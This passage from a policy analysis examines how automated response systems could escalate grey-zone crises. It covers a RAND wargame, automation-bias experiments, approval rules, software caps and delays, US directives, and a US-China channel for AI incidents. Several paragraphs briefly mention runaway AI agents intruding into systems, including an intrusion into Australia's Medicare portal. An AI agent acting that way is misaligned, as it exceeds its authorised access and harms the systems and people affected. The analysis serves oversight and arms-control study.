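5. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
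6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important. The Americans couldn't tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk. The first deaths resulted from a decision by the United States and Japan that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which seems more like ordinary human escalation than a runaway program.

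RAND reports that players in a wargame used different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government that shows resolve by giving software more freedom removes a check on its own escalation just when the other side is most likely to test that resolve.

The RAND researchers also compared ways of mixing people and machines. They expected the least escalation where people decide and mostly machines are at risk, which roughly describes the American and Japanese forces in the game, and the most where machines decide and people are at risk, as with China's crewed submarine. The drawback of the first arrangement was that it left the allies reacting to China's moves. The tanker and the patrol boat both have crews, so a coastal state that automated its decisions before replacing its boats with uncrewed ones would end up with the second, more dangerous arrangement.

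RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such a crisis would escalate. Different players might have ignored the blockade or responded with a protest. The machines were imagined future systems, so the game is better evidence of how people react to puzzling machine decisions than of what real machines would decide. The game also began close to open conflict, with a cyberattack on an aircraft carrier, which is far more serious than a tanker slowing down over a cable.

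### Why most incidents do not spiral

Cyber conflict between states has escalated less in practice than it did in the wargame. States have broken into each other's networks for decades, and these operations have rarely led to military force. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars had collected, including that it escalates within cyberspace "but not yet out of it". Lohn notes that many writers consider the effects of cyber operations small and reversible, and that some see the operations as a "pressure release valve" that lets states hurt each other without fighting.

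Albania's dispute with Iran escalated without either side using military force. Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack on government services in July 2022 and broke off diplomatic relations that September. Within days, another cyberattack hit Albania's border-control system. Israel did bomb a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

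Another proposition on the same list is that cyber conflict may invite escalation, miscalculation and instability. Even the reassuring proposition allows for escalation inside networks, and two systems that escalated only there could still shut down hospitals or power stations.

The loss of a drone also seems to provoke less than the loss of a crew. In RAND's game, Wong recalls, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". In experimental wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, military officers generally responded with less force when a drone was shot down than when a crewed aircraft was. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump prepared a strike but called it off. He said the strike might have killed about 150 people and would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

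The Sasakawa Peace Foundation says RAND's game escalated partly because there is less psychological resistance to attacking uncrewed equipment. Drones may therefore lead to milder responses to each incident but also to more incidents. In the game, the allies lost patience after attacks on a second type of uncrewed target.

Governments also often do less than the loop model assumes. After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO consulted and moved more aircraft to its eastern flank, but did not strike Russia. The *Newnew Polar Bear* sailed home after breaking a gas pipeline. Diaz wrote his playbook because he thinks allied governments respond too late and too weakly. In the model, their a is usually well below 1, and a grey-zone aggressor chooses acts that will keep it there.

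### Whether the restraint would survive automation

Much of this restraint came from people who had time to reconsider. Trump said that he stopped the strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due. An automated system programmed to retaliate for the loss of an aircraft would have gone ahead, unless its designers had made an exception for drones. Past crises are therefore weak evidence of how events would unfold with systems that leave no time to reconsider.

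Designers can write restraint into the rules. Software isn't subject to anger or electoral pressure, and it will apply a factor of 0.5 to the hundredth provocation as it did to the first. Recognizing when the other side is backing down is harder. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A system that can't recognize a conciliatory move will keep responding to the hostile ones, and the simulated crises described earlier give little reason to trust a language model to do better.

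The risk of escalation depends heavily on whether the automated action affects the other state. Blocking an intruder gives a foreign government almost nothing to respond to, so software can do it at any speed with little risk of a spiral. Disabling a foreign server or jamming a ship's navigation gives that government more reason to respond. As far as outsiders know, governments have seldom let software take such actions, so the evidence that they don't lead to escalation comes mostly from cases in which people decided on each one.

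A real loop is probably most likely on a computer network. An exchange there can take seconds, and the target of an automated counterattack may be unable to tell it from a new attack. If the target's software then strikes back, the two systems are in the same position as the booksellers' programs, except that the damage starts with the first exchange.

### What is known about China and Russia

More is publicly known about the parts of Chinese and Russian systems than about the systems as a whole. China's military has made "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports command and weapons, a central aim of its modernisation. In 2024, Chinese military researchers described ChatBIT, an intelligence-gathering and decision-support tool they had built on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. A Chinese state company has also placed sensor platforms in the South China Sea, and these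 could provide the detection stage of a response system.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that China's AI companies and armed forces are already tightly integrated. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and are arguing for closer ties of the same kind in the United States. Their remark concerns how China organises its research and doesn't establish that China has a system that detects grey-zone acts and responds to them automatically.

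Russia's national system for detecting cyberattacks and coordinating responses, GosSOPKA, collects incident reports from government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its publicly described role is defensive. The best-known example of Russian automation is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers built in the 1980s so that nuclear missiles could still be launched if an attack had killed the country's leaders. In most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Perimeter shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of a retaliation, but it is a last resort in nuclear war and has little to do with cables and drones.

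There appears to be no publicly documented case of two states' automated response systems escalating against each other. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments keep such systems secret and an exchange between two network defences might be over in seconds. Each side would then see what looked like an ordinary attack by the other in its records, and might never learn that its own software had helped to cause it.

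## Human approval, built-in limits and agreements between states

A person who has to approve each response can stop two systems from escalating against each other, but only if they notice something the software missed.

### What an approver can check

Suppose at 2:20 a.m. the coastal state's software recommends sending the patrol boat after the tanker, and a duty officer has to approve it. She can check the evidence by looking at the radar track and asking whether two warning signs come from the same data feed. She can weigh the alternatives if the screen lists the options the software rejected, with their drawbacks. The screen should give the probability of sabotage as 1.2%, because "60 times as common among hostile ships" sounds much more alarming. She also needs to know how many minutes remain before the tanker clears the cable, and what the software will do if she doesn't answer.

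Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An officer who is asked only whether to send a boat may never consider a radio call.

An officer's approval works like a second detector, so its value depends on how often she is right. The detector described earlier raises about 100 false alarms and 1.8 true alerts a year. If the officer rejects 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the true alerts, she approves about 20 false alarms and 1.6 true alerts, so her approvals are right about 7.5% of the time. That is about four times the rate for the software alone, but far below the 33% needed to justify boarding. To reach 33%, she would have to reject about 97% of the false alarms.

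### Experiments on trust in machine advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little, and both errors have killed people. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to automatic identification errors and partly to a custom of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but that the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

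People may trust an AI too much, which researchers call automation bias, or distrust it without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. To measure both, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

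People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds where they could. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Moderate experience of AI may therefore make an officer more likely to defer to it. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and many participants had good reason to accept help, since they averaged 53% in the practice rounds, when guessing would give about 50%.

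Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two.

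This is encouraging evidence for training, although the cadets were volunteers and not officers in a crisis. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure may overstate their distrust, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it.

Neither experiment used a language model, which can add a fluent explanation to its advice. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people given such explanations overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty reduced the problem. The participants were answering quiz questions, so the effect on trained officers could be smaller.

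Neither aircraft test measured omission, or failing to act because the software raised no alert. Nobody in the Australian government noticed the intrusion into the Medicare portal, so a rule requiring human approval would have made no difference. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners attentive and measure what they miss. The coastal state could do the same with invented ship tracks, as long as the software could not act on them.

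### Limits built into the software

The simplest limit is a cap on what the software may do without approval. The coastal state could let it hail ships and point cameras but require an officer's approval for anything more. This limits the damage from a single mistake. The cap should also cover the total number of actions, because wrongly blocking one internet address may cost a company only €10, but blocking 20,000 would cost €200,000. But every response above the cap has to wait for an officer, and a saboteur may choose a night when no officer is on duty.

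If the software is allowed to take only reversible steps, the state can undo a response to a false alert. Each step should also expire automatically, so that ending it doesn't depend on someone acting. For example, a network block could end after 24 hours unless a person renews it. These limits weaken deterrence, because an attacker who risks only a one-day block loses little by trying again.

Requiring independent evidence protects against faulty or forged data. But waiting for a second source takes time, and the state then catches fewer hostile ships, as the earlier two-sensor example showed. The software also has to trace each report to its origin so that it doesn't count one forged track twice.

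A delay before responding allows time to find innocent explanations. Suppose the software waits five minutes before sending the patrol boat, and in that time radio replies clear up 60 of the year's 100 false alarms. At €100,000 for each unnecessary trip, the state saves €6 million. If the delay makes the boat too late for one in five of the 1.8 hostile ships, and each timely arrival prevents €5 million of damage, the delay costs €1.8 million. It is therefore worthwhile if it clears up more than 18 false alarms a year, though a five-minute delay in responding to an attack on a computer network would be ruinous.

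Limiting how many times software may respond can stop an escalation spiral. Suppose each side replies with 1.1 times what it received, but the coastal state's software may reply only three times before an officer takes over and stops replying. The two sides' replies to a false alarm of size 1 then add up to about 8.5 instead of growing without limit. An opponent could use up the three replies with harmless provocations and then attack, so the software should call in an officer at the limit rather than switch off the defence.

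Developers can also design the software to stop automatic responses when conditions fall outside the range they tested. The coastal state's detector normally raises about two alerts a week. Twelve in one night would suggest a broken sensor, forged tracks or unusual weather, and the detector's usual error rates would no longer be a good guide. But twelve alerts might also mean a coordinated attack, so this limit could halt the automatic response when the state most needed it. The sensors should therefore keep running while people take over the decisions.

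### The case against waiting for approval

Critics of slow approval argue that a grey-zone aggressor wins by finishing before the defender decides. The *Eagle S* cut four more cables after Finnish authorities first contacted it, which shows the damage that delay can allow. It is unclear, however, how much of the delay came from approvals and how much from getting a boarding team to the ship.

The Pentagon has adopted a similar argument for defences against drones. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo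 Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

It is reasonable to treat delay as harmful, as the earlier decision rule does. But the memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If officials must justify only their refusals, they have a reason to approve doubtful requests. ExecutiveGov adds that the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so it helps units obtain defences faster without giving them more freedom to fire.

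Governments can also save time by delegating authority in advance. If only a minister can approve a patrol and officials need 20 minutes to reach her, the tanker will have crossed the cable by then. She could instead sign a standing order that lets the duty officer send a patrol boat whenever a large ship stops broadcasting its position and slows down near the cable. The order might also let him board the ship inside territorial waters if the cable detects an anchor. It should name the place, the evidence required and the permitted actions, and expire after perhaps a month so the minister has to reconsider it.

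Such an order can work alongside the attribution thresholds that Diaz wants governments to set before a crisis. Giving the authority to an officer is safer than giving it to software, because an officer can hold back in a situation the minister did not foresee. But no officer will be fast enough for actions that must happen in seconds, so the choice in those cases is between software and no response.

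### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input.

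The directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force and is not confined to wartime. But it leaves out most of the tools that a state would use in the grey zone, as its application to the tanker's case shows:

| System | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software that recommends boarding | No, because it is not a weapon |
| Unarmed drone that films the tanker | No |
| Program that disables a foreign server | No, because the directive leaves out cyber capabilities |
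| Jammer that chooses its own targets, if it counts as a weapon | Yes, but it may not need senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming drones | Yes, but it may not need senior review |
| Armed boat that chooses and attacks ships by itself | Yes, and senior officials must approve it before development and again before use |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision-support systems too, with a named person accountable for each engagement and records of how the software produced its advice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. These proposals would close part of the gap, but mainly for targeting. Advice to board a tanker or expel a diplomat might still not be covered.

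The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. An updated directive may therefore differ from the 2023 text described here. The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

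The American military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new version refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes people as initiating actions today, so the change would move them from being in the loop to being on the loop, as monitors. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is consistent with the doctrine only if it refers to current practice.

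### International principles

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to more grey-zone activity because it also covers decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by October 2024. It asks states to train people to understand what their systems can and cannot do, and to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Because it addresses armed forces, it might not cover a civilian coastguard.

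NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Under its principles of responsible use, systems should be lawful, reliable and traceable, and people should be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. The principles also apply in peacetime, but they don't specify which responses need approval or how much evidence each requires, so two allies could follow all of them and still give their software very different powers.

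### Agreements on incidents at sea

States have long had agreements that aim to stop peacetime encounters from escalating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the best-known one, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in 1972, after years in which their ships and aircraft harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required their ships to stay clear of each other to avoid collisions. It also barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and from shining searchlights on a ship's bridge. The navies reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

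The agreement covers acts well below armed conflict, and crews can apply it without judging intent because both sides can see whether a gun is pointing at a ship. A similar agreement for automated systems could forbid uncrewed boats from coming within a set distance of crewed ships, and their software could check that they comply.

But the agreement could not prevent deliberate risk-taking. In 1988, Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The agreement also did not prohibit tampering with cables. A similar agreement might keep a naval escort from threatening the coastal state's patrol boat, but it would not make the tanker raise its anchor.

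In 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of China and the United States, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The code covers navies, but coastguards and fishing fleets exert much of the pressure in the South China Sea.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The White House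 text did not name the agencies that would run the channel or define the incidents it would cover.

The United States and China were still setting up the channel in November. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes it as covering serious incidents involving each country's own models.

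In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. The first condition matters because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

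The channel would therefore cover some acts below armed conflict, mainly intrusions by runaway agents. It is much less clear that it would cover a cut cable, a patrol boat sent on bad advice or an automated counterattack that worked as its designers intended. It also would not help European states in a dispute with Russia.

A warning is useful only if the other side has reason to believe it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion from China was deliberate, and Beijing then calls it an accident. If China would say this after 80% of real accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, the probability of an attack falls to

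0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%

If China would give this explanation equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 30%. Records that the victim can check, like the matching credentials in the Hugging Face case, would make the explanation more persuasive. But they might reveal how a company's models work, and Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

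Officials also need time to confirm and send a warning. If two network defence systems trade attacks every five seconds and a warning takes an hour to arrive, they will complete 720 exchanges before it does. The channel can interrupt this escalation only if at least one side's software has a built-in delay or a limit on repeated responses.
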